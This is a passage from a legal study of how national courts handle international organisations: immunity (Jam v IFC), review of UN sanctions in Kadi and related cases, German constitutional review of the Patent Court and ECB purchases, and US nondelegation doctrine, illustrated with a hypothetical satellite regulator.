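The dispute was over the statute's wording, which gives organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. In 1945 foreign governments were in practice almost completely immune. The State Department adopted restrictive immunity in 1952, which protects a government's sovereign acts but not its commercial ones, and Congress enacted that rule in 1976. The IFC argued that the 1945 act gave organisations the immunity foreign governments had when it was passed, while the claimants argued that organisations' immunity changed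 with the law on foreign governments.

In February 2019 the Supreme Court agreed with the claimants by seven votes to one. It reasoned that "same as" keeps the two kinds of immunity linked as the law changes, and that a statute referring to a general body of law normally means that law as it stands when a case arises. The US government had long taken the same view. Howe (2019) reports in *Opinion analysis* that Breyer, who dissented, would have kept immunity in commercial cases too, because organisations differ from states and removing it risked unwelcome consequences. Some organisations do work that looks commercial by its nature, and lending money is the IFC's whole purpose.

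The majority thought the consequences would be limited. An organisation's charter can set a higher level of immunity, as the IMF's does, and a development bank's loans to governments, made on policy conditions, might not count as commercial. The government also had "serious doubts" that this suit would pass the rest of the test.

Those doubts proved correct when the case returned to the lower courts. The exceptions at issue in the 1976 act lift immunity only if a suit is "based upon" commercial activity in the United States, or upon an act performed there in connection with commercial activity elsewhere. The claimants said their suit was based on decisions in Washington, where IFC staff had approved payments and failed to supervise the borrower. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021).

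The judges relied on a Supreme Court case about an American woman who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. Under that case, a court must identify the core of the suit, which there was the accident in Austria, because nothing was wrong with selling the pass. The judges said the IFC's payments likewise would not have been wrongful without the plant's operation and the injuries in India. The claimants replied that only the defendant's own conduct should count, and that ordinary liability rules do not require a defendant to have committed the last harmful act. The court denied that it was imposing such a requirement and said its ruling was specific to this complaint.

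Another claim against a lender for a foreign project seems unlikely to do better, because a lender's mistakes take place mostly at its headquarters and hurt people only through what the borrower builds somewhere else. After the trial judge's ruling on remand, EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* had predicted that the 2019 decision would not allow even a few suits to proceed.

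The claimants also argued that the IFC's founding treaty waives its immunity by providing that "[a]ctions may be brought" against it. Federal courts in Washington, D.C. read such clauses narrowly, as covering only suits that help the organisation do its work, such as those by creditors who would not lend to it otherwise. The appeals court had ruled in 2017 that the clause did not cover the claimants' suit. SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* shows that the Supreme Court refused on 25 April 2022 to hear the case again, which ended seven years of litigation without any court deciding whether the IFC had been negligent.

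### When a suit can succeed

A claimant's chances depend first on whether the body has immunity. ICANN, a Californian corporation, does not. Against a treaty organisation, the safest claim relies on a contract in which the organisation waives its immunity. Suppliers and lenders can demand such a waiver before they sign, but people living near a project have no chance to negotiate one.

Courts have let some employees sue without a waiver because the organisation offered no adequate alternative. In 2005 the French Court of Cassation let a dismissed employee sue the African Development Bank, which had no staff tribunal when it dismissed him. In 2009 the Belgian Court of Cassation rejected the immunity of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, in *Siedler*. The organisation had an appeals commission, but its governing council appointed the members for two-year terms, and the judges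 did not consider the commission independent. Together with the Srebrenica decision, these rulings suggest that European courts will set immunity aside when an employee has no adequate alternative, but are much more reluctant to do so when a claim concerns the core of an organisation's mission.

In the United States, after *Jam*, a claimant can sue an international organisation only if its charter does not grant fuller immunity and the case concerns a commercial act whose core lies in the country. A dispute over building work at a Washington headquarters might qualify. The case note *Jam v. International Finance Corp* adds that American judges can dismiss a case about events abroad if another country's courts are better placed to hear it. A group of international lawyers quoted there object to the whole approach, because organisations carry out the functions their members assign to them and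 the distinction between sovereign and commercial acts does not fit. Their objection has some force for a lender such as the IFC, but it matters less for a regulator, since ordering companies to stop launching satellites is not something a business does in a market. Norland's company would therefore lose against the Orbital Traffic Organisation under both the American and European rules, unless the treaty provided otherwise.

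The host state has more influence than any other country, because claimants often sue where an organisation has its offices and staff. Most of that influence lies with its government, which negotiates the headquarters agreement. In the United States, the president can also reduce an organisation's statutory immunity without asking the other members. Host governments have mostly used their position to protect the organisations. The Dutch minister stopped the enforcement of a Dutch judgment, and the US government supported the UN's immunity in the cholera case. A state whose courts regularly ruled against the organisations it hosts would be breaking promises to the other members, and might lose the headquarters.

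The International Law Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 may eventually help claimants, because they recommend the kind of remedy that the Haitian victims lacked. But an American court that followed *Georges* could accept that the UN had fallen short of the guidelines and still dismiss the case.

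## Can a court block the national measure that carries out the body's decision?

In the satellite company's suit against Norland's ministry, the court judges only the ministry's rule and leaves the council's ban in place. De Wet calls this kind of review incidental review, and it is also known as indirect review.

Nollkaemper (2009), in *The European courts and the Security Council*, found that most reported challenges to Security Council decisions target the national measures that carry them out, because states usually write the decisions into their own law before applying them. He adds that in most countries even a decision with direct effect would not override the constitution, though the Netherlands is one of the few exceptions. Few people whose constitutional rights are infringed by a UN measure have won in national courts, even though the constitution's priority should give them a good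 chance, because a ruling for the claimant can leave the country in breach of a treaty. European judges have developed several ways of deciding when to accept such a breach.

### Equivalent protection

The German Constitutional Court developed the earliest of these tests in a dispute over an export deposit. A trading company, Internationale Handelsgesellschaft, had paid the deposit for a licence to export maize meal from the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. It lost part of the deposit when it exported less than it had promised. The European Court of Justice, the Community's highest court, had upheld the deposit rules and ruled that national constitutions could not affect the validity of Community law.

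The German judges did not accept this. In *Solange I* (1974), they held that German courts could test Community measures against the German constitution as long as the Community had no catalogue of fundamental rights comparable to Germany's. They also pointed out that the Community had no directly elected parliament. The company still lost, because the judges found that the deposit did not violate its rights.

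Over the next twelve years the European Court of Justice built up case law on fundamental rights, the Community's institutions formally committed to respecting those rights, and voters began electing the European Parliament directly. In *Solange II* (1986), a case about a refused licence to import mushrooms, the German court decided that the Community's general standard of protection was now good enough. It would stop reviewing Community measures as long as that standard lasted. In 2000 it added that a claimant must show in detail that the standard has generally fallen, so a single bad decision is not enough.

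The European Court of Human Rights adopted a similar test in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005). A Turkish airline had leased two aircraft from Yugoslavia's national carrier shortly before the Security Council imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia. In 1993 Ireland impounded one of them at Dublin airport under a Community regulation that carried out the sanctions. The airline, which nobody accused of trying to evade the sanctions, complained that Ireland had interfered with its property.

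The Strasbourg judges first found that Ireland had no choice, because the regulation was binding and the European Court of Justice had confirmed that it covered the aircraft. They then found that the Community protected fundamental rights in a way at least equivalent to the European Convention on Human Rights, both in the rights it recognised and in its means of enforcing them. Equivalent meant comparable, since requiring identical protection would make cooperation between states unworkable. The judges therefore presumed that Ireland had respected the convention by doing what its membership required. The airline could have rebutted this presumption by showing that protection in its own case had been "manifestly deficient", but it did not.

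A claimant in Germany must therefore prove that the whole system has deteriorated, while in Strasbourg a serious failure in one case is enough. The Strasbourg presumption also covers only what an organisation strictly requires, so a state that had discretion must answer for how it used it. Even so, the presumption is hard to rebut. The court first found it rebutted in 2021, in a case where France had surrendered a man under a European arrest warrant to a Romanian prison with inhuman conditions.

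In *Bosphorus*, the Strasbourg judges assessed only the European Community's protection of rights, although the order to impound aircraft had come from the Security Council. Unlike the Community, the UN committee that listed terrorism suspects had no courts of its own. The judgment did not settle what should happen to a person whom the UN itself had listed.

### Kadi

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on a Security Council sanctions list. In 1999 the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of the Taliban, and it later extended the order to people associated with Osama bin Laden and Al-Qaeda. The Council's sanctions committee kept the list. At first, according to Finlay's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a proposed name was added unless a committee member objected within 48 hours. There was no formal way to get off the list until November 2002, when the committee adopted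 a procedure that required a government to take up the case and every member to agree to the removal.

The committee listed Kadi in October 2001. The EU carried out the listing through a regulation with the UN's list as an annex, so it froze his assets in Europe without any European official examining the evidence against him. He asked the EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance, to annul the regulation as far as it concerned him, arguing that it infringed his rights to property, a fair hearing and effective judicial review.

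The court dismissed his case in September 2005. It reasoned that the UN Charter gave the Security Council's decisions priority over EU law, and that because the EU had no discretion over the list, reviewing the regulation would mean indirectly reviewing the Council. It made one exception, for peremptory norms, which bind even the Council. Hovell (2016), a lawyer at the London School of Economics, criticises in *Kadi* how the court applied this exception. The judges treated the rights to a fair hearing, to property and to a remedy as peremptory, which few international lawyers would do, and then found that none had been violated, although critics widely agreed that the sanctions system lacked due process.

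Kadi appealed to the European Court of Justice. Miguel Poiares Maduro, the advocate general who advised the judges, proposed a version of the *Solange* test, under which the court would respect the Council's decisions if the UN gave equivalent protection to fundamental rights. He thought it did not and recommended annulment.

The judges annulled the regulation in September 2008, relying on the EU's own constitutional standards. They held that the EU treaties form an autonomous legal system, which an international agreement cannot prejudice. They considered that they were reviewing an EU measure and that their ruling would not affect the priority of the Council's resolution in international law. The EU had not told Kadi the reasons for his listing or the evidence, so he could not defend himself and no court could check the case against him. The judges also looked briefly at the UN's "focal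 point", an office that had accepted removal requests directly from listed people since 2006. They found the procedure still essentially diplomatic, because any committee member could veto a removal.

The judges kept the regulation in force against Kadi for up to three months, because annulling it at once would have given him time to move his money before the EU could correct its mistake. The European Commission used that time to obtain a summary of reasons from the UN committee, send it to Kadi and consider his reply. It listed him again in November 2008.

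Kadi sued again. *Judicial Review of Measures Implementing Security Council Resolutions* (2013) reports that the Commission argued judges should correct only obvious errors, such as a mistake about the identity of the person listed. In September 2010 the lower court, by then renamed the General Court, annulled the new listing but made clear that it was following the 2008 ruling reluctantly. The Commission, the EU's Council of Ministers and the United Kingdom appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals in July 2013.

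Under the 2013 judgment, when a listed person disputes the allegations, the EU authority must produce information or evidence showing that the listing rests on a "sufficiently solid factual basis". It cannot withhold this material from the judges on grounds of secrecy, although the judges may keep sensitive material from the listed person. The judges disregard any reasons the authority offers nothing to support, but one well-founded reason is enough to uphold a listing.

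None of the allegations against Kadi passed the court's review. One was that he had owned firms in Albania that channelled money to extremists, but the UN's summary did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. Other allegations were specific enough, but the EU had no evidence to rebut his detailed denials.

By then the judgment made little practical difference to him. The UN committee had taken him off the list in October 2012, after he applied to its new Ombudsperson, and the EU had then done the same. He won in 2008, 2010 and 2013, but none of the judgments released his money. The first allowed time for a new listing, and the second could not take effect while the appeals were pending. The annulments mattered mainly because they threatened to open a gap in the sanctions that the Security Council could not close by itself.

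### Lesser demands in London and Strasbourg

The UK Supreme Court reviewed similar freezes in *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010) without deciding whether the UN or the British constitution ranked higher. The Treasury had frozen people's assets by orders under the United Nations Act 1946, which lets the government make whatever provision seems "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain Security Council decisions. Parliament does not have to vote on these orders.

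One of the orders covered anyone whom the Treasury had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. It was meant to carry out a 2001 resolution that left states to identify terrorists themselves. The judges held that the resolution required a freeze on people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, and that the Treasury had gone further by including suspects. The other order applied automatically to everyone on the UN's Al-Qaeda and Taliban list and gave them no effective way to challenge their listing in court. The judges ruled that Parliament could authorise such an interference with basic rights only in clear words, and that the general words of the 1946 act were not clear enough. One judge dissented on the second order because it did exactly what the Council had required, which he thought was the act's purpose.

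The Treasury asked the court to suspend its ruling, as the European Court of Justice had done in *Kadi*. The court refused because a suspension would have obscured the fact that the orders had never been lawful. On 10 February 2010, two weeks after the main judgment, Parliament passed a temporary act that retrospectively validated the orders against terrorism suspects until the end of the year. For people on the UN list, the government could rely on the EU regulation, which the ruling did not affect.

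The ruling therefore released almost nobody's assets, but it led to better safeguards. In December 2010 Parliament passed a permanent act that normally required the Treasury to have a reasonable belief, rather than a reasonable suspicion, that someone was involved in terrorism before freezing their assets. The act also let people appeal to a court. Because elected legislators, rather than the Treasury, had now decided to restrict people's rights, the government could defend the new rules as Parliament's own choice.

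In *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights required less than either of these courts had. According to the UN, Khalaf Al-Dulimi had been head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. In 2003 the Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of senior former Iraqi officials and transfer them to a fund for rebuilding Iraq. A UN committee listed Al-Dulimi and a company he managed, and Switzerland began to confiscate their Swiss assets. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court checked that their names were on the list but would not consider whether they belonged on it.

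In 2013 a smaller panel of Strasbourg judges had applied the equivalent protection test and found a violation, because the UN's procedure for this list fell well short of that standard. In 2016 the court's Grand Chamber also found a violation, by 15 votes to 2, without applying the test. It held that the resolution contained no clear words excluding judicial review, so Switzerland could have obeyed the Council and still given the claimants access to a court. The Swiss courts only had to give the claimants a genuine chance to submit evidence and then check that the listing was not arbitrary.

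The Grand Chamber avoided a direct conflict with the Council by reading the resolution this way. One objection to this reading is that the Council had told states to freeze the assets "without delay" and transfer them "immediately", which seems to leave little time for a trial. The ruling in *Al-Dulimi* would not help many claimants, because they have to show that a listing is arbitrary, perhaps without having seen much of the evidence behind it, whereas in *Kadi* the authority had to support its allegations.

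### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009, fifteen months after the first *Kadi* judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the Al-Qaeda list. At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and set out the arguments. The committee still had to agree unanimously to remove a name, so a single government could keep someone on the list indefinitely. In June 2011 the Council changed the rules so that the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless every member of the committee agrees to keep it, or a member refers the case to the full Council.

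By 26 September 2024, 102 cases had gone through the whole process, and the committee had granted 71 requests and refused 31, according to the Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*. It had removed 66 individuals and 28 entities as a result. Requests succeeded more often at first. The committee had granted 62 of the 84 requests it had decided by early 2021, according to the United Nations (2021), but it granted only nine of the 18 it decided between then and September 2024. The people with the weakest cases against them may have applied first, although there are too few cases to prove it.

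Hovell argues that the Ombudsperson reviews listings better than judges can. The office can see more intelligence than a foreign court, and it considers whether a listing has a reasonable and credible basis today, while a court looks at the original decision. She criticises the European Court of Justice for dismissing the procedure in 2013 without examining it properly. The United States and other governments are unlikely to give intelligence to a court in Luxembourg, so the judges could annul justified listings for lack of evidence.

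That is a serious objection, but Malanjum's own account partly supports the judges. He acknowledges that the committee gives people no due process when it first lists them, and that he does not review that decision. His office had 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information, but in the two cases it completed in the six months to September 2024, seven states did not answer its requests. Its staff depend administratively on the UN Secretariat, which Malanjum regards as a structural problem, and the UN's cash shortage was disrupting his travel to interview petitioners. The post had also been vacant for months after one of his predecessors left in 2017, and according to the UN nobody had been appointed by 7 February 2018.

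Some shortcomings have been easier to fix. Petitioners previously received only a summary of the Ombudsperson's report to the committee, but since June 2024 they have been entitled to a redacted copy of the full report.

### How much of this did litigation cause?

Hovell is certain that *Kadi* was the most important cause of the new office. The UN General Assembly, the Secretary-General, a UN special rapporteur and the UN Human Rights Committee had all criticised the lack of due process, with little effect. European judges had leverage that these critics lacked, because money might have escaped the sanctions through the EU if the regulation had lapsed. The dates fit her account. The Security Council created the office after the 2008 judgment, and strengthened it nine months after the General Court annulled Kadi's second listing and ruled that the original version of the Ombudsperson did not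 amount to effective judicial review.

However, reform began before the 2008 judgment. The committee adopted rules for removal in 2002, after the three Swedish citizens had sued, and the Council created the focal point in 2006. Governments were also pressing for better procedures. Switzerland, Germany and Sweden commissioned a 2006 study by Brown University researchers that included an ombudsman among its options. In December 2008 the chair of the sanctions committee told the Council, in remarks that Finlay quotes, that its sanctions regimes were "increasingly under pressure" and linked recent changes to the demand for fair procedures. He did not say how much of that pressure came from the courts.

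The limits of the reform are better evidence that litigation influenced it. When the Council strengthened the Ombudsperson in 2011, it also moved the Taliban to a separate list, and people on that list lost access to the office. People on the Iraq list never had access, and the Strasbourg court's ruling for Al-Dulimi did not change that. The Council gave its best procedure only to people on the list that EU judges had repeatedly refused to enforce. Litigation probably kept the Council's permanent members from putting off a proposal that several governments already supported. It seems less likely that a judgment would have achieved this without those governments, which still had to negotiate the new rules.

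### What a successful challenge needs

A challenge of this kind needs a national or EU measure, and courts do not always treat the actions of national officials as national measures. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the Strasbourg court heard complaints about the international mission in Kosovo, including one from the father of a boy killed by an unexploded cluster bomb that nobody had cleared. Although national troops were involved, the court attributed the conduct to the UN and declared the complaints inadmissible.

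Whether a court can block the measure also depends on its legal form. The British orders were open to challenge because a minister had made them under an act of Parliament, and British judges cannot annul an act itself. If Norland has a similar constitution, its government could protect the satellite ban by having parliament write it into a statute. The company would then lose much of its case, but parliament would have had a chance to reject the ban.

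The person challenging the measure must also have standing, meaning that the law allows them to bring the case. Kadi had standing because the EU regulation named him. The satellite company would have it if the regulator refused its licence. People harmed because an international body was too lenient are in a much weaker position, since there may be no measure to annul. If the council had rejected the ban and a collision had later destroyed another operator's satellite, Norland's courts would have had no rule to review. Indirect review therefore tends to favour those who want less regulation over those who want more.

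The national authority defending the measure may know little about the reasons for it. The EU had only the UN committee's summary of the case against Kadi, because the governments that proposed his name had not shared their intelligence. Norland's ministry might likewise have the council's ban but not the collision forecasts behind it, some of which might have come from other countries' military agencies. Under the *Kadi* standard, the ministry would risk losing unless it obtained enough of this material to defend the ban. A court following *Al-Dulimi* would uphold the ban unless the company could show that it was arbitrary.

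Finally, the judges have to be willing to rule against the measure, and many are not. In 2007 Turkey's highest administrative court rejected Kadi's challenge there and told him to seek redress at the UN. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court did much the same that year to Youssef Nada, another man on the list, although the Strasbourg court later found that Switzerland had violated his rights. Nollkaemper doubts that Swiss or Turkish judges would have deferred as readily to, say, the UN's civil aviation agency. He thinks they were judging the importance of fighting terrorism, though they presented the question as one of legal hierarchy. If he is right, courts may be more willing to review the decisions of technical bodies than those of the Security Council.

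*Countering Anti-Constitutional Argument* (2009) interprets the European Court of Justice's 2008 judgment as a response to the constitutional courts of the EU's member states, which might have challenged EU law if the European court had failed to protect fundamental rights. On this view, the warning that the German judges gave in 1974 over a maize deposit influenced how the EU treated the UN more than thirty years later.

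Finlay opposes this kind of review because sanctions work only if every country applies them, and money moves to wherever they lapse. Halberstam and Stein (2009), in *The United Nations, the European Union, and the King of Sweden*, accept that involving several legal systems can add protection for rights or opportunities for obstruction. They want courts and the UN to engage with each other's standards. The Security Council had reason to engage with the EU's standards because EU banks hold a large share of the world's money. The Orbital Traffic Organisation's council would have less reason to respond to a Norland court if few launches took place in Norland.

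## Can a constitution limit the powers handed over, or take them back?

In the asset-freeze cases, European judges mostly asked whether an international decision had infringed someone's rights. A claimant can also argue that an international body never had the power it used, because the country did not transfer it properly or because the body went beyond the powers it received. Norland's satellite company made the second argument against the licence ban. Constitutional courts have considered such arguments both before a treaty takes effect and many years afterwards. They have also decided who may end a country's membership.

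### Before the country is bound

A court ruling against a treaty does the least damage before ratification, because the government has not yet made a binding promise. In France, the president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber of parliament or sixty members of one chamber can ask the Constitutional Council whether a treaty conflicts with the constitution. If it does, France has to amend its constitution or stay out of the treaty. The Council found conflicts in the EU's Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and in the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1999. France amended its constitution and ratified both times.

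The EU can ask its Court of Justice for a similar opinion. In 2011 the court objected to a draft treaty for a European patent court that would have included countries outside the EU. Governments rewrote it as the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court, which only EU members could join. The new court would rule on patent disputes for all participating countries, and national authorities would have to enforce its decisions.

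The German parliament approved the agreement unanimously in March 2017, but only about 35 members were in the chamber, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the later case, *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020). Hilge and Klopschinski report in *The German Law Ratifying the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* that a private person complained to the Constitutional Court on 31 March 2017. He argued that the agreement in effect amended the constitution and therefore needed the approval of two-thirds of all members of parliament.

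The judges agreed in 2020 and declared the approval void. The constitution assigns judicial power to German courts, so giving an international court exclusive authority over some disputes changes the constitution in substance, even if its text stays the same. The judges also held that an ordinary citizen could object to the voting procedure, because the right to vote includes a right to have parliament follow the constitution's procedure when it gives power away. They reasoned that a country can seldom recover transferred powers on its own, so a faulty transfer would leave citizens subject to an authority they had never validly approved.

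Three judges dissented. They thought that the right to vote protects the substance of democracy and does not entitle citizens to challenge formal defects, at least where parliament had meant to approve the transfer and could lawfully do so. They also predicted that governments would seek two-thirds majorities for almost any institution with close ties to the EU, to be safe. That would give a minority in parliament a veto that the constitution's drafters had not intended.

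The ruling covers fewer bodies than its reasoning might suggest. It rests on Article 23 of the constitution, which deals with European integration, and the judges applied that article because the patent court was closely tied to EU law. Article 24 lets Germany transfer powers to other international organisations by an ordinary statute. Germany could therefore probably join the Orbital Traffic Organisation with a simple majority, although the court's argument about lost powers would apply equally to that transfer.

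Parliament corrected the approval by voting again. In November 2020, 570 of the 709 members of the Bundestag, the lower house, voted for an approval act, and the upper house passed it unanimously in December. Opponents filed two new complaints and asked the Constitutional Court to stop ratification while it considered them. The judges refused in the summer of 2021 because the complainants had not adequately shown how the agreement violated their rights. The Unified Patent Court opened on 1 June 2023.

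One person had delayed the whole project for more than three years, because the agreement could not enter into force without Germany, one of the three countries with the most European patents. But the second vote did not change the agreement. A two-thirds rule gives opponents bargaining power only when they hold more than a third of the seats, and here they held far fewer.

### After the country is bound

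The same court can also review how a body uses its powers after receiving them. When it allowed Germany to ratify the Maastricht Treaty in 1993, it reserved the right to check that European institutions stayed within the powers the treaties gave them. This ultra vires review is separate from the *Solange* test, which concerns fundamental rights. In 2010 the court limited the review by saying it would let the European Court of Justice rule first, and would object only if an institution had obviously exceeded its powers in a way that significantly shifted power from the member states to the EU.

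The German Federal Constitutional Court's press release *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) gives the judges' arguments for letting national courts review EU acts, but only within limits. If every country's courts could readily decide whether EU acts were valid, EU law would no longer apply uniformly. But if no national court ever could, EU institutions would have sole authority over the treaties and could in effect amend them by interpretation. The judges thought the member states, as "Masters of the Treaties", had not agreed to that.

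A case about the European Central Bank (ECB) tested these principles. From March 2015 the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area bought government bonds to raise inflation towards 2 per cent. By November 2019 their purchases under this programme totalled about €2.1 trillion. Several groups of Germans complained that the ECB had a mandate for monetary policy but was making economic policy, which the treaties leave largely to national governments. The German court referred the question to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2018 that the programme was within the ECB's mandate.

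On 5 May 2020 the German judges refused to follow that ruling. *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, gives the vote as seven to one and calls the decision unprecedented. The two courts disagreed about proportionality, the principle that an EU measure should go no further than its purpose requires. The European judges had looked only for manifest errors and had disregarded the programme's economic effects, which the German judges said included cheaper borrowing for governments, losses for savers and the survival of companies that would otherwise have failed. The German judges found the European ruling incomprehensible on this point and held that the European court had itself acted ultra vires, or beyond its powers.

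They then did their own review and found that the ECB had not shown that it weighed its inflation target against these effects. They did not hold that the ECB lacked the power to buy bonds. They also accepted, with serious misgivings, the European court's finding that the programme did not break the ban on financing governments.

The German court could not give orders to the ECB, so it ordered German institutions to act. The government and parliament had to press the ECB to assess the programme's proportionality. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision that justified the programme. Otherwise, the Bundesbank would also have had to sell the bonds it already held, though it could do so slowly.

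The European institutions publicly conceded nothing. The ECB (2020) took note of the judgment the same day and said it remained committed to its mandate. European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records that on 8 May the Court of Justice restated that only it could declare that an EU institution had broken EU law. Two days later the president of the European Commission said that the final word on EU law always belonged to that court.

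The ECB and the German authorities found a way to keep the purchases going past the deadline. The Governing Council discussed the programme's benefits and side effects at its June meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. On 2 July the Bundestag voted that this met the court's demands, the finance ministry agreed, and the Bundesbank carried on buying. Some of the original complainants asked the court to enforce its judgment, arguing that the ECB had not adopted the kind of new decision the judges had described. The court rejected their request in the spring of 2021.

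In June 2021 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany, which allow it to take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. It argued that the German ruling had violated the primacy of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice. It closed the case in December after the German government formally recognised both principles and promised to use every means available to avoid another such ruling. That promise has limited value, because a government cannot tell an independent court how to decide.

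The judgment did get the ECB to explain itself, and the ECB's 2021 strategy made an assessment of proportionality part of its regular decision-making, though the bank might have done this anyway. As in *Kadi*, the judges had asked for reasons and allowed about three months, so the institution could comply without giving up its policy. A finding that the ECB had no power to buy government bonds would have been much harder to resolve. The threat was credible because the Bundesbank is the largest central bank in the euro system, whereas the same order from a court in Malta would hardly have affected the programme.

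Other governments could use the precedent for their own purposes. Poland's prime minister, whose government was in dispute with the EU over the independence of Polish judges, praised the German ruling as one of the most important in the EU's history. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which critics regarded as under the government's influence, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. The German judges had tried to prevent this by requiring that any excess of power be obvious and significant, but each national court decides for itself whether that requirement is met.

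### A decision that never becomes law

American courts have limited international bodies by refusing to treat their decisions as domestic law, without ruling on whether the bodies have exceeded their powers. The leading case concerned the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Its parties banned methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries from 2005, but exempted whatever amount they agreed was necessary for "critical uses".

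The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes. In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also said that countries should take account of available stocks and allow critical uses only after taking every feasible step to minimise those uses. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule that authorised the maximum for both total use and new production. The rule also let other users draw on the stocks, which seemed to be at least as large as the whole year's allocation.

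The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued to make the EPA follow the parties' conditions. It established standing to sue, which people harmed by lenient regulation often fail to do. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit inferred from the statistics that the rule would give cancer to two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members, and considered this enough for standing.

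NRDC still lost. It argued that Congress had allowed exemptions only as far as they were "consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and that the protocol left the exemptions to the parties, so the parties' decisions defined what the EPA could do. The judges said this reading raised serious constitutional problems. If the decisions were law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The judges avoided the problem by interpreting the protocol as "an ongoing international political commitment". They compared it to a hypothetical fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. They thought nobody would say that this agreement had changed American law.

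The court held only that Congress had not clearly given an international body binding power in this case, and did not rule out that Congress could do so. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was narrow. His main point was that the parties' decisions filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting ambiguous words in it. He also considered it an open question whether American courts must follow an international tribunal whose authority the United States has accepted. The Supreme Court largely answered that question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), where it held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was binding on the United States internationally but was not automatically enforceable in American courts.

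The phrase "political commitment" also looks weak in light of *Medellín*, because the D.C. Circuit could have refused to enforce the parties' decisions without suggesting that they were merely political. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an early blog post on the case, discussed this question under the subtitle "Are IO Decisions Really Only Political Commitments?". As evidence, the court cited the other parties' failure to object when they met again after the EPA's rule took effect. They might equally have been satisfied with the rule, or have wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States.

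The protocol also allows a stronger kind of decision, called an adjustment, which changes the phase-out schedule without ratification. Congress defined the protocol to include adjustments, but both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to decide whether Congress could define it that way. For methyl bromide, Congress took the safer course of telling the EPA to follow the schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, so legislators knew exactly what they were adopting. But Congress has to act again whenever the schedule changes, which could be a serious drawback for a fast-moving technology.

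### Could Congress delegate power to a foreign body?

American constitutional law forbids Congress to give away its power to legislate. This rule has seldom stopped Congress from giving discretion to federal agencies. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. The usual test is whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

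In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied that test to a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage of revenue that telecoms companies must pay into the fund, and a private non-profit company prepares the financial estimates behind it. The court upheld both arrangements by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC whom to help and with what kinds of service, and had limited it to collecting only what was sufficient. The company was subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its figures.

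Although the case did not involve an international body, which is neither a federal agency nor a private company, it suggests what a court might accept. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) quotes the court's statement that a private party's recommendations must not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". If the same rule applied to a treaty organisation, a federal agency could adopt the organisation's decisions one by one, even if it almost never rejected any. A law that made those decisions automatically binding on American companies would be harder to defend in court. However, an agency that is free to reject decisions cannot guarantee other countries that it will comply.

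The reasons for the rule against delegating government power to private parties apply fairly well to a foreign body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set conditions for smaller ones, partly because the two groups were competitors. An American satellite company could make a similar complaint if governments with rival satellite industries dominated the Orbital Traffic Organisation's council. Defenders of the treaty would reply that the president negotiates with those governments and the Senate or Congress approves the treaty, whereas the small coal producers had no such representation.

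*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the *Harvard Law Review*'s commentary on the case, notes that Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Neil Gorsuch both suggested that the limits on delegation are looser in foreign affairs, because the president has constitutional powers of his own there. That reasoning supports letting Congress give discretion to the president, but it does not obviously extend to officials of an international organisation. Kavanaugh also thought that agencies raise a constitutional problem if the president cannot freely dismiss their heads, and no president can dismiss another country's delegate to such an organisation.

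The law on enforcement powers is even less certain. Congress authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to investigate and fine people in racing, subject to later review by the Federal Trade Commission. After *Consumers' Research*, one federal appeals court held that this violated the Constitution because the corporation could open cases and impose penalties that took effect at once, without the commission's permission. Another upheld the law because the commission could review sanctions and write rules to restrain the corporation. Requests for Supreme Court review were pending as of 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the first view prevails, a foreign inspectorate's power to fine American companies directly would be hard to defend in court. The Senate can also restrict such powers in advance, as it did when it set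 conditions on chemical weapons inspections.

### Who may take the country out?

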